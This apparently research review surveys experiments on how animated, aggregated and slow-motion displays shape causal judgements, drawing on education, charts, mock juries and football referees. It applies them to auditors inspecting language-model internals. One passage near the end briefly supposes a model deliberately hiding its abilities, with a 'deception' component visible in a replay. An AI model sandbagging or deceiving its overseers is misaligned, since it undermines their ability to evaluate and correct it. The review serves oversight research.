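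Lowe (1999) found that novices watching animated weather maps paid attention to whatever stood out visually and could not extract the causal information they needed to understand the weather. An auditor watching a network could similarly follow the brightest component instead of the one that affects the output. Cues such as arrows, colours or fading can address this problem by directing viewers to the important parts.

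Cues such as arrows and colours have improved learning in some experiments but not in others. In the 2016 meta-analysis, the average advantage of animation over stills was nearly the same with cues (0.20) as without them (0.23). This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of cues, because stills can have them too. Some research suggests that cues can discourage people from exploring the rest of a display.

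Adding buttons or arrows to an existing animation may not be enough. *Principled animation design improves comprehension of complex dynamics* argues that designers should reconsider the animation itself instead of just making it resemble its subject. The paper notes that major improvements in people's mental models of how something works had been hard to achieve with other methods.

### Algorithm animation

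Teachers have long used animation to explain algorithms. An animation of a search might highlight each point in a network as the program visits it. Such an animation resembles a display of a neural network more than a film of a cistern does, because it represents computation and the designer chooses how things move on the screen.

Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko (1999) taught college students about depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before returning to try another, and the binomial heap, a way of organizing data. According to Tversky and colleagues, animations helped students no more than still graphics did when students used the still graphics to predict what the algorithm would do. Berney and Bétrancourt's four effect sizes from these experiments range from 0.34 in favour of animation to 0.31 against it.

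Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002) reviewed 24 experiments on algorithm visualization and concluded that how students used a visualization mattered more than what it showed. Activities such as predicting the next step generally helped students, while watching alone helped less reliably.

Later averages don't suggest a large benefit from motion alone. Berney and Bétrancourt found an effect of 0.11 across 13 comparisons about computing, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.35. Tekdal (2013), a newer study, is an exception. It tested a program visualization environment on students learning programming, and Castro-Alonso and colleagues calculated a significant effect of 0.81 in favour of the environment. The test measured how well students could program, so it doesn't show whether the environment would have made them better at finding a fault in somebody else's program.

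Attribution graphs also resemble concept maps, diagrams of ideas joined by labelled lines. Adesope and Nesbit (2013) compared animated and static concept maps of the human nervous system, both with spoken narration. The effect sizes favoured animation, at 0.17 for remembering facts, 0.21 for applying concepts and 0.34 for understanding them. Castro-Alonso and colleagues calculated a non-significant overall effect of 0.17. If animating an attribution graph has a similar effect, an experiment would need hundreds of participants to detect it reliably.

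### Students and auditors

Students learn from displays made by someone who already understands the subject. The animation of the cistern is correct, and the teacher knows which valve to mark with an arrow. Auditors, however, often don't know whether a display leaves out something important, and its designer may not know where the fault is. Highlighting a component in an audit would suggest that it matters before the auditor has tested whether it does.

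The tests also differ from auditors' work, since students usually have to remember, explain or apply what a lesson taught them. Only three of the 140 comparisons in the 2016 meta-analysis tested the ability to analyse material, which is closer to what auditors do. The average effect in those three was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.98, so animation could have been much worse or much better than stills.

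Memory also matters less in an audit, because auditors can keep the display open and return to it, whereas students usually answer questions after it has gone. An animation's transience may therefore do less harm in an audit if the software lets auditors pause and replay it.

A few experiments asked people to find faults. In one by Kieras (1992), students learned to operate a fictional energy system, the "Star Trek Phaser Bank", and to diagnose its malfunctions. Those with an animated diagram did better than those with a still diagram or only text. Tversky and colleagues object that students could use their diagrams during the test, so the experiment measured how well they could read a diagram instead of what they had learned. This makes the experiment more relevant to auditors, who also work with the display in front of them. But if the animated diagram showed which parts were active when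 a fault occurred, this extra information could explain its advantage.

There are conflicting accounts of an experiment by Park and Gittelman (1992) on troubleshooting an electronic circuit. Tversky and colleagues report that students did better with animation, and attribute this to details missing from the still version. Castro-Alonso and colleagues list three effects from the same experiment, all in favour of stills, but they may have reversed the sign if the test counted something like errors, for which lower scores are better. In another experiment, Swezey and colleagues (1991) taught people to troubleshoot a model engine with either television or slides, and the difference was close to zero (−0.05).

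Even in these experiments, students diagnosed machines they had just learned to operate, so they knew what normal behaviour looked like. Auditors often have no description of how a sound version of the network would compute its answer. They also have to decide whether there is a fault at all, and animations that help people diagnose known malfunctions may not help auditors avoid false alarms.

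## Experiments on causal judgement from averaged and animated charts

The students in those experiments studied machines whose parts acted on one another, but people who read a chart of data often have to decide whether there is a causal link at all. Researchers have tested this decision directly, mostly with crowdworkers and everyday topics such as breakfast and school grades.

### Aggregation and perceived causes

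Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, tested whether the same data look more causal in some charts than in others. They generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6 and labelled them differently for each topic, so the same data could relate breakfasts to grades or smoking to lung cancer. Each of 136 people saw four topics, each in a different format. The bar graph split the data into two groups and showed the average of each, the text stated the same averages, and the scatter plot showed every point.

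Participants first wrote down what they concluded. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a causal statement, for example that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often.

| Format | Agreement with the causal statement | Wrote a causal conclusion | Wrote a correlational conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar graph of two averages | 76.6 | 33.8% | 52.9% |
| Text with two averages | 71.3 | 39.0% | 50.0% |
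| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% | 75.7% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 20.6% | 69.1% |

People wrote causal conclusions nearly twice as often when they had only the two averages. Their ratings differed less between formats. The plausibility of each topic's causal link accounted for about 27% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 3% for the format. The experiment measured how readily people accept a cause rather than how accurately they identify one, because a high rating wasn't always a mistake. Smoking, for example, does cause lung cancer.

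These formats differ in both their marks and how much they average the data. To separate the two, the researchers removed the topics, labelled the variables with letters, and sorted the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups. They drew the group averages as bars, lines or dots, and 129 people rated the charts.

| Marks | 2 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 72.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Lines | 94.4 | 84.9 | 54.1 |
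| Dots | 87.2 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| All marks | 84.8 | 83.0 | 63.7 |

Overall, charts with fewer groups looked more causal, but nearly all of the difference was between 8 and 16 groups. Bar charts looked most causal with 8 groups, and the differences between dot charts were not significant.

Aggregation also made people more willing to agree that the variables were merely correlated. Those ratings averaged 92.3 with 2 or 8 groups and 69.8 with 16, about the same drop as in the causal ratings. People may have thought that the coarser charts showed a stronger relationship of any kind, which would be understandable because two averages always lie on a straight line, however scattered the underlying data.

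In a third experiment, people saw the paired values without averaging, and their causal ratings averaged 50.2. The difference between this and the rating for charts with 16 groups is probably about half as large as Xiong and colleagues report. They give the 16-group rating as 77.2, but that figure matches the average across all three levels of grouping, and the 16-group charts averaged 63.7. The charts without averaging also plotted the two variables in separate panels, which made any relationship harder to see.

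The researchers suspect that two bars remind people of a controlled experiment. Two participants mentioned experiments when they saw the bar graph, although the instructions said the data came from a survey. An auditor could make the same mistake with a pair of bars comparing a model's average output on inputs where a component happened to be active with its average output on inputs where the component was inactive. That chart could look identical to one comparing the output before and after a knockout, but only the knockout chart would show the result of an intervention.

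### How strong a causal belief the data justify

Agreement ratings don't show how much confidence in a cause would have been reasonable. Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, calculated a standard for comparison. They asked people to divide 100 votes among possible causal explanations, each drawn as a small graph with arrows, and compared the votes with the probability that the data gave to each graph. For two explanations, A and B, the measure is:

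causal support for A = log [P(data if A) / P(data if B)] + log [P(A) / P(B)]

The first term measures how much better A predicts the data than B does. The second is the belief in A relative to B before seeing any data. Kale and colleagues treated the explanations as equally likely beforehand, which makes the second term zero.

Suppose that half of untreated people catch a disease. Explanation A is that a treatment cuts the risk to 30%, and B is that it does nothing. Three of ten treated people fall ill. This result is 2.28 times as probable under A as under B. The natural logarithm of 2.28 is 0.82, and A has a probability of 69%. If 6 of 20 fall ill, the proportion is the same, but causal support doubles to 1.65 and A's probability rises to 84%. With 30 of 100, it exceeds 99.9%. (The researchers didn't fix the risks like this. They averaged over 10,000 simulated sets of possible risks.)

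Votes can be converted to the same scale. Someone who gives A 60 votes after seeing ten patients has log odds of log(60/40), or 0.41. If they give A 65 votes after seeing twenty, their log odds rise to 0.62. Their belief moved by 0.21 while the evidence moved by 0.82, so their responsiveness is 0.21/0.82, or about 0.26, where 1 is ideal. Kale and colleagues call this sensitivity, but it is a different measure from d′. They measured bias separately, as the number of votes people give A when the evidence favours neither side. An unbiased person would give A 50.

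The analysis of the first experiment covered 408 crowdworkers, who each judged whether a treatment worked in 16 datasets of between 100 and 1,500 people. Some saw a table of numbers, others bar charts, and others icon arrays, which draw one circle per person. Two more groups had bar charts that they could merge or filter by clicking. Responsiveness was far below 1 with every display, and no display was reliably better than the table.

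The 519 participants in the second experiment knew that the treatment worked and had to choose among four explanations: a gene affected the disease, the treatment's effectiveness, both or neither. Responsiveness was again low.

People responded too little to two kinds of evidence. They responded less to evidence for a causal link than to evidence against it and, with most displays, less to large samples than to small ones. When the evidence was neutral, they usually gave the treatment fewer than 50 votes. In the second experiment, they also gave too few votes to the explanation in which the gene had both effects, with every display except the table. People who respond too little to evidence can also overestimate a link, by leaving too many votes on one that the data almost rule out.

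Of the 284 participants who described a strategy in the second experiment, 79% gave an adequate way of checking whether the gene affected the disease, but only 29% mentioned sample size. Inattention may explain part of the low responsiveness. In the first experiment, the planned attention check would have excluded 48% of participants, so the researchers relaxed it.

Interactive charts helped only when people chose useful comparisons. People who had the filtering charts but didn't click barely responded to the evidence, because the relevant comparison appeared only after they applied a filter. In the first experiment, people who could merge bars grouped the data by gene almost as often as by treatment, although the question was about the treatment. They were slightly less responsive to the evidence when they used the controls, but this difference wasn't reliable.

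Participants in the two sets of experiments seem to have erred in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues found that people readily accepted causes, while Kale and colleagues found them reluctant to do so. Kale's participants may have been more cautious because they divided votes among explanations, including that there was no effect, whereas Xiong's rated a single causal statement. If so, auditors could benefit from writing down alternative explanations before reading a chart, but neither set of experiments tested this.

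### Comparing similar cases

Another approach is to change which averages a chart compares. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (Borland, Wang and Gotz, 2024) describes a program called CoFact that does this. When a user selects part of a dataset, an ordinary chart might compare the selected cases with all the others. CoFact also picks out a "counterfactual subset", the unselected cases that most closely resemble the selected ones on the other recorded variables. These are real cases, unlike the altered images in the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy.

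Suppose a model rejects 60% of applicants from one postcode and 30% of everyone else. The first group also has less work experience, so the gap could come from the postcode or the experience. If the model rejects 55% of the most similar applicants from other postcodes, the postcode probably explains little of the gap. If it rejects only 30% of them, the evidence that the postcode explains the gap is much stronger.

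In a 2021 user study by the same research group, people who saw the counterfactual subset were significantly better than those who didn't at recognizing correlations that other variables explained, and less likely to mistake them for causes. But the extra information made the charts more complicated and slowed people down.

Matching can't help with a chart of a whole dataset, because there are no unselected cases to compare. Close matches may not exist, and even those that do may differ in something nobody recorded. Which cases count as similar also depends on the question. For an auditor who can run the model, changing the postcode directly is better than matching. Matching is more useful when the auditor has only records of past decisions.

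### Beliefs that people bring to a chart

In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) measured what people believe before they see any data. Ninety-two people rated 56 pairs of things, from 1 to 5, on how much an increase in one would cause an increase in the other. Eighty-six gave the lowest rating to ice cream sales and shark attacks, and 85 gave one of the two highest ratings to alcohol consumption and liver disorders.

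Another 229 people answered the same questions with charts showing associations from none to very strong. The data were invented, but participants learned this only at the end. Both the charts and prior beliefs affected the ratings. Going from the weakest association to the strongest raised the average rating by 1.26 points for pairs with a weak prior belief and by 1.01 points for pairs with a strong one, so the same chart can have less effect on people's judgements when they already find a cause plausible.

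This isn't necessarily a mistake. Prior belief is the second term in the causal support formula, and one flat chart shouldn't convince anyone that alcohol is harmless to the liver. The study had no correct answers, so it can't show whether people gave their beliefs too much weight. It also doesn't isolate the effect of chart format, because the researchers used line charts for changes over time, bars for categories and scatter plots for continuous measurements. Any difference between the charts could therefore come from the type of data.

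However, for pairs that people were unsure about, those who saw a chart were more confident than those who saw none, regardless of how strong an association the chart showed. An auditor with no firm view of what a component does might similarly become more confident just because they saw a chart.

### Animated trends and transitions

The charts discussed so far showed all their data at once. An animated chart shows its data in sequence, so it places the same demands on viewers' memory as an animated lesson.

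In 2008, George Robertson and colleagues compared animated bubble charts with two static alternatives. One traced each bubble's path, and the other used small multiples, with a separate small chart for each item. *Graphical Perception in Animated Data Visualizations* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) reports that people were slower and less accurate with the animation than with the static charts. *Motion-Based Visual Encoding Can Improve Performance on Perceptual Tasks with Dynamic Time Series* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds that animation was the fastest and most engaging way to present a trend. The disadvantage appeared when people had to analyse the data themselves, as an auditor does.

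Animation can also connect two views of the same data, for example by having points glide to new positions when a chart's axes change. Jeffrey Heer and George Robertson found in 2007 that breaking such a transition into simple stages reduced errors in tracking objects and improved understanding. A 2014 study by Fanny Chevalier and colleagues found almost no benefit from staggering, in which items start moving at slightly different times. Staging and staggering are different techniques, although Wu and colleagues describe the two results as opposed. A viewer who can track a point may still not know why its value changed.

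Wu and colleagues' own experiments used two-second animations of five bars. People watched one marked bar and estimated the greatest height it reached. Their estimates were more accurate when the bar was coloured than when it had a circle on it, with a difference in error of about 32%. When the bar rose and fell steadily, the number of frames per second made no difference. When it rose to a sharp peak, adding ten frames per second increased the error by about 22%. Each frame lasts half a second at 2 frames per second but only a thirtieth of a second at 30, so people could easily miss the peak at higher frame rates.

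In a second task, people estimated when the peak occurred and how sharply the bar changed, as well as its height. Their error in height was about 1.65 times as large as when they judged height alone. They judged the time of the peak poorly, and their answers clustered around the beginning, middle and end of the animation. This would be a serious weakness if an auditor had to work out which of two components peaked first. Wu and colleagues didn't include a static version of either animated task, so they can't say how much a line chart would have helped.

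Hu and colleagues included a static version. In their first experiment, 189 people watched charts with two to four lines for five seconds and then chose the line with the highest average, the greatest variability or the largest outlier. The lines appeared together in some animations and one after another in others. Some displays kept completed lines visible, while others erased them.

Across the animations, showing the lines one after another reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, and keeping earlier lines visible raised them by 36%. With four lines, people judged averages best when the lines grew together and stayed on the screen, and outliers best with the static chart. The two displays were equally good for variability. With two lines, moving dots that left no trace were best for averages and outliers. Animation becomes riskier as the number of things to compare increases,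 but it doesn't always overload memory.

People liked the static chart best, but preference predicted accuracy poorly. With four lines, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.05 and 0.24, depending on the task. A second experiment, with 100 people, suggested that people also prefer animations that are too fast. Participants preferred a length of about 5.2 seconds, at which they judged averages correctly 55% of the time. They were most accurate at about 6.5 seconds, with 65% correct. This gap is probably inflated, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the best length. Their statistical model implies that the extra time would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

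### Single cases in motion

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome, so viewers see the variation directly. A conventional chart instead shows an average with error bars, which indicate how much values vary or how uncertain the average is.

Suppose two quantities follow bell curves with averages of 50 and 55, each with a standard deviation of 10. If they vary independently, the second is higher in about 64% of cases. If they rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9, it is higher in about 87%. The averages and error bars are the same in both situations. If each frame of an animation shows both quantities from the same case, viewers can estimate this percentage by noticing how often the second bar is taller.

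In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar found that such plots outperformed error bars and violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, for judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another. Kale, Hullman and others reported in 2019 that the plots also helped untrained people judge trends in ambiguous data. Both tasks required people to account for variability.

A static chart could offer the same advantages by drawing a line between the two values in each case. Viewers could then count the lines that slope upwards without remembering any frames. With hundreds of cases, the lines would overlap and an animation might be easier to read, but neither format would show what caused the difference.

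Whether an auditor needs averages or individual results depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know how much a knockout lowers a model's output overall can compare two averages, though the chart should also give the number of inputs and label the data as coming from a knockout. To find out whether the knockout affects most inputs slightly or a few severely, the auditor needs to see individual results. These would also reveal a network that reaches the same output by different routes.

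Animation is a reasonable choice for showing how much results vary, or for helping viewers follow a few items from one view to another. Static charts are safer for finding a brief peak, comparing many lines or checking the order of events. None of these experiments tested whether replacing an average with a hypothetical outcome plot makes people less likely to see a cause that isn't there.

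## Mock-jury and video-review experiments on reconstructions and slow motion

Jurors and referees often judge the cause of an event from a display someone else made. A juror may watch an animation that one side commissioned, and a video referee may watch a tackle at a quarter of its real speed. Auditors are in a similar position when they watch a replay of a model's computation, because its designer chose what to include and how fast to play it. Researchers have used mock trials and sports footage to test how such choices affect judgements.

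### Animations of a fatal fall

In 1997, Saul Kassin and Megan Dunn asked mock jurors to decide whether someone found dead outside a building had fallen from the roof or jumped. The main physical evidence was the body's distance from the building, either 5–10 feet, which suggested a fall, or 20–25 feet, which suggested a jump. A computer animation of the incident either agreed with this evidence or contradicted it.

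The distance is informative because a falling body keeps roughly the sideways speed it had when it left the roof. A person falling from a 20-metre roof, for example, takes about two seconds to reach the ground. Landing 5–10 feet out requires a sideways speed of about 0.75 to 1.5 metres per second, which is walking pace or slower, while landing 20–25 feet out requires 3 to 4 metres per second, which is more like a running jump.

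*Animating justice*, from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, reports that the animation helped jurors when it matched the physical evidence but could also mislead them. Norris reports in *Computer-generated images influence trial results* that when the animation showed an accidental fall ending 20–25 feet from the building, a significant number of people believed this could happen. They had the correct distance, but the animation gave them the wrong explanation for it. Similarly, an auditor might trust an animation of a network over a knockout result that contradicts it.

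In 2006, Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson found that the effect of animations on jurors depended on the case, so one mock trial can't show how strong that effect is in general.

In *Technology on trial*, Rempel and Burke (2023) gave 238 undergraduates the transcript of a fictional murder trial. The students received the defendant's testimony on its own, with a static visual aid, or with an animation of his version of events. His testimony fitted the other evidence for some students but not for others.

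The odds of an acquittal were about five times as high with the animation as with the static aid or no aid. If 30% of jurors would acquit the defendant without the animation, about 69% would acquit him with it. Some of the difference may come from details that the animation showed and the static aid left out.

Students who saw the animation were more likely to acquit with either version of the testimony. If the increase was about the same for both, the animation made them more willing to believe the defendant but no better at telling whether his story fitted the evidence. In signal detection terms, this would be a change in threshold with no change in d′.

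An animation can also reproduce mistakes in the evidence behind it. Norris describes a graphic sequence shown in court at the trial over Meredith Kercher's murder. Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito's successful appeal called its validity into question because it was based on flawed forensic evidence. An animated attribution graph would have a similar weakness wherever the simplified model used in place of the network behaves differently from the network.

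### Crashes that seem inevitable

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and they can measure it by asking two groups how likely an outcome seemed at an earlier moment:

hindsight bias = average estimate of people who know the outcome − average estimate of people who don't

If people who know that two cars crashed say a crash was 60% likely beforehand, and people who don't know say it was 40% likely, the hindsight bias is 20 percentage points.

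*The Propensity Effect* (Roese, Fessel and colleagues, 2006) tested whether animated reconstructions increase hindsight bias. Participants either read a description of a traffic situation with diagrams or watched a computer animation. They read about or saw normal traffic, a driver's error without the resulting accident, or both the error and the accident. Roese and Vohs report in *Harvard Business Review* that hindsight bias was more than twice as large in people who watched the accident as in people who had text and diagrams.

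People who saw the driver's error in the animation, but not the accident, were far more likely than other participants to say that they could see an accident coming. Their estimates were even higher than those of people who knew the outcome, which reverses the usual hindsight bias. Roese and colleagues named this the propensity effect and attributed it to the combination of visible motion and an obvious end point. It occurred only with animations, and only when people made their judgement shortly before the crash.

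The University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* reports a sample of 117 undergraduates. If they were divided equally among the six combinations of two formats and three amounts of information, each group would have had only about 20 people. The estimate that animation roughly doubles hindsight bias is therefore imprecise.

Fessel and Roese (2011), in *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making*, suggest a reason for the increase. A reconstruction makes events easier to follow, but it can also hide gaps and uncertainty in the data. For example, an investigator may know only that a car was travelling between 40 and 60 miles per hour, but an animation has to show a specific speed. Viewers who find the reconstruction easy to understand may take that ease as a sign that it is right.

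Auditors are vulnerable to hindsight bias because they usually know a model's answer before they examine the model's internals. In their review, Roese and Vohs (2012) write that this bias can make people fixate on one causal explanation and neglect other reasonable ones. They also report that asking people to consider other causes of the outcome can reduce the bias. This gives some support for having auditors write down alternative explanations before they read a display.

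### Slow-motion footage of a shooting

Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse (2016) tested whether playback speed affects judgements of intent. They showed people real surveillance footage of an attempted robbery in which the robber shot and killed a shop assistant. Those who watched in slow motion were more likely to think that the robber had planned the killing. Slow motion had a similar effect on judgements of an illegal helmet-to-helmet tackle in American football. These first four experiments had 1,610 participants.

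To estimate how slow motion could affect a trial, researchers simulated juries by drawing groups of 12 people who had watched the footage at the same speed. Of 1,000 simulated juries, 39 unanimously favoured a first-degree murder verdict after regular footage and 150 after slow motion, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*.

The effect on each viewer was much smaller than those figures suggest. If jurors vote independently, the chance of a unanimous verdict is the share of viewers who favour it raised to the twelfth power. The two results then imply that about 76% of viewers favoured the verdict at regular speed and 85% in slow motion. Requiring all 12 jurors to agree turns this nine-point difference into a nearly fourfold difference in the chance of a unanimous verdict. The simulation also leaves out the discussion that real jurors have before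 they vote.

According to Caruso and his co-authors, slow motion biased viewers partly because it made them feel that the gunman had more time to think before he acted. They felt this even when they knew how many seconds had really passed. Converse told the University of Virginia that one of the most troubling results was that this knowledge did not undo the bias. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, letting viewers see the footage both at regular speed and in slow motion reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

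*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) also tested whether labelling the playback speed helps. Participants watched four basketball fouls at regular speed, half speed and quarter speed, and rated from 0 to 10 how intentional each was. One group saw the speed in a corner of the screen. In the full sample of 102 people, ratings were higher at quarter speed than at regular speed, but the effect was small (about 0.28 standard deviations). Half speed made no significant difference.

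The label lowered ratings at every speed, including regular speed, and did not significantly reduce how much slow motion raised them. It seems to have made people more cautious in general. People were also better at spotting fouls in slow motion, so the slower clips did help them see what happened.

### Elite football referees

Those viewers were mostly untrained, so they might have been easier to influence than people who judge video for a living. Two studies of elite football officials reached different conclusions.

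Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, had 88 referees from five countries judge 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half the tackles in real time and half at quarter speed. Both versions of a clip contained the same footage, so the study comes close to comparing informationally equivalent displays, although the slow version also gave referees four times as long to look.

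Referees agreed with a panel of former referees on 63% of slow-motion clips and 61% of real-time clips, a difference that was not statistically significant. But slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher punishment by about 2.5. The statistical model's coefficients imply the following shares of red cards for a typical referee and clip.

| Panel's decision | Red cards in real time | Red cards in slow motion |
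|---|---|---|
| No card | 1% | 2% |
| Yellow card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | 41% | 63% |

Referees watching in slow motion sent off more of the players who deserved it and more of those who didn't. The best-fitting model shifted every decision towards severity by the same amount, so slow motion changed the referees' threshold rather than their ability to tell tackles apart. This shift is hard to see in the percentage of correct decisions, partly because the panel thought that 54 of the 60 tackles deserved a card, and a harsher referee loses little accuracy when so few tackles deserve no card.

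Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found that slow motion did not generally make officials' judgements more severe. In their study, 80 elite English officials watched each of 60 incidents twice before deciding. The officials judged the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time after two slow viewings and 56.3% of the time after two in real time, a difference that was not significant. When they watched an incident once at each speed, the order did not significantly affect their judgements of intent.

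In slow motion, officials judged incidents that had earned a yellow card in the match less severely and incidents that had earned a red card more severely. This suggests that slow motion helped them distinguish between the two kinds of incident better, unlike the uniform shift in the earlier study. However, their decisions agreed with those of a panel of senior referees about equally often at both speeds (55.4% in slow motion and 55.0% in real time).

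The studies may conflict partly because of how the researchers edited the footage. Every clip in the English study lasted six seconds, so the real-time versions showed more of the build-up and aftermath, while the slow ones showed mostly the contact. The officials in that study also answered a direct question about whether the act was deliberate, whereas the referees in the 2018 study decided whether there had been a foul and what the punishment should be.

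Neither panel provides a known correct answer the way a planted fault does. Nobody can check what a player intended, so a higher intent rating in slow motion isn't necessarily less accurate. Hüttner and colleagues raise the possibility that people underestimate intent at regular speed and overestimate it in slow motion.

The evidence for slow motion is better when the question is about visible facts. In an earlier study, Spitz and colleagues found that slow motion helped referees decide whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where many players are in contact at once, but did not help them choose the punishment. The sport's rule-makers similarly recommend slow motion for judging the point of contact and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence.

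### A slowed replay of a model

Slow motion in these experiments was at most four times slower than real life. An animated replay of a language model is slowed far more. A model with 126 layers that produces 50 tokens per second spends about 0.16 milliseconds on each layer, so a replay at one layer per second is more than 6,000 times slower than the computation. The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of replays that slow. Hüttner and colleagues cite research in which extremely slow movement stopped looking human, and viewers no longer thought of the actor as having a mind.

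The explanation based on time to think doesn't fit a network well either. A gunman who has five seconds rather than one has more time to reconsider, but slowing a replay adds no computation to the run it shows. Slow motion could still mislead an auditor judging something like intent, such as whether a model hid its abilities on purpose. If a component labelled "deception" stays bright for 20 seconds before the answer appears, the answer may look premeditated. This is only a prediction, and the conflicting results from referees weaken it.

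The footage of the shooting and the tackles could also make viewers angry or eager to punish someone, which a grid of predicted words is unlikely to do.

The results on reconstructions are more relevant to auditors because they depend less on judging a person's character. Jurors worked out how a body falls, and the traffic studies concerned where cars were heading. Fessel and Roese argue that any computer-generated visual can clarify the data but can also make people overconfident. An animated attribution graph might show a smooth pulse travelling through a region where the method can't explain the network's activity. Viewers would see a continuous process, although the researchers know only parts of it.

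Auditors also have an advantage over jurors because they can change a component and run the model again, whereas jurors can't repeat the fall with a different starting speed. Auditors lose this advantage if they watch the replay and conclude that there is nothing left to test.

Researchers could test the propensity effect on auditors by stopping a replay of the logit lens before the last layer. Suppose "Paris" has just overtaken "France" and its probability is rising. Some participants would watch this as an animation, others would see the same layers in a still grid, and all would estimate the chance that "Paris" is the final answer. Unlike judgements of a player's intent, these estimates can be checked by counting how often a word with a similar rise at that layer remains the top prediction through the last layer in other runs. If the animation group's estimates were further above that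 rate than the grid group's, the motion would have made the answer seem more certain than it was.
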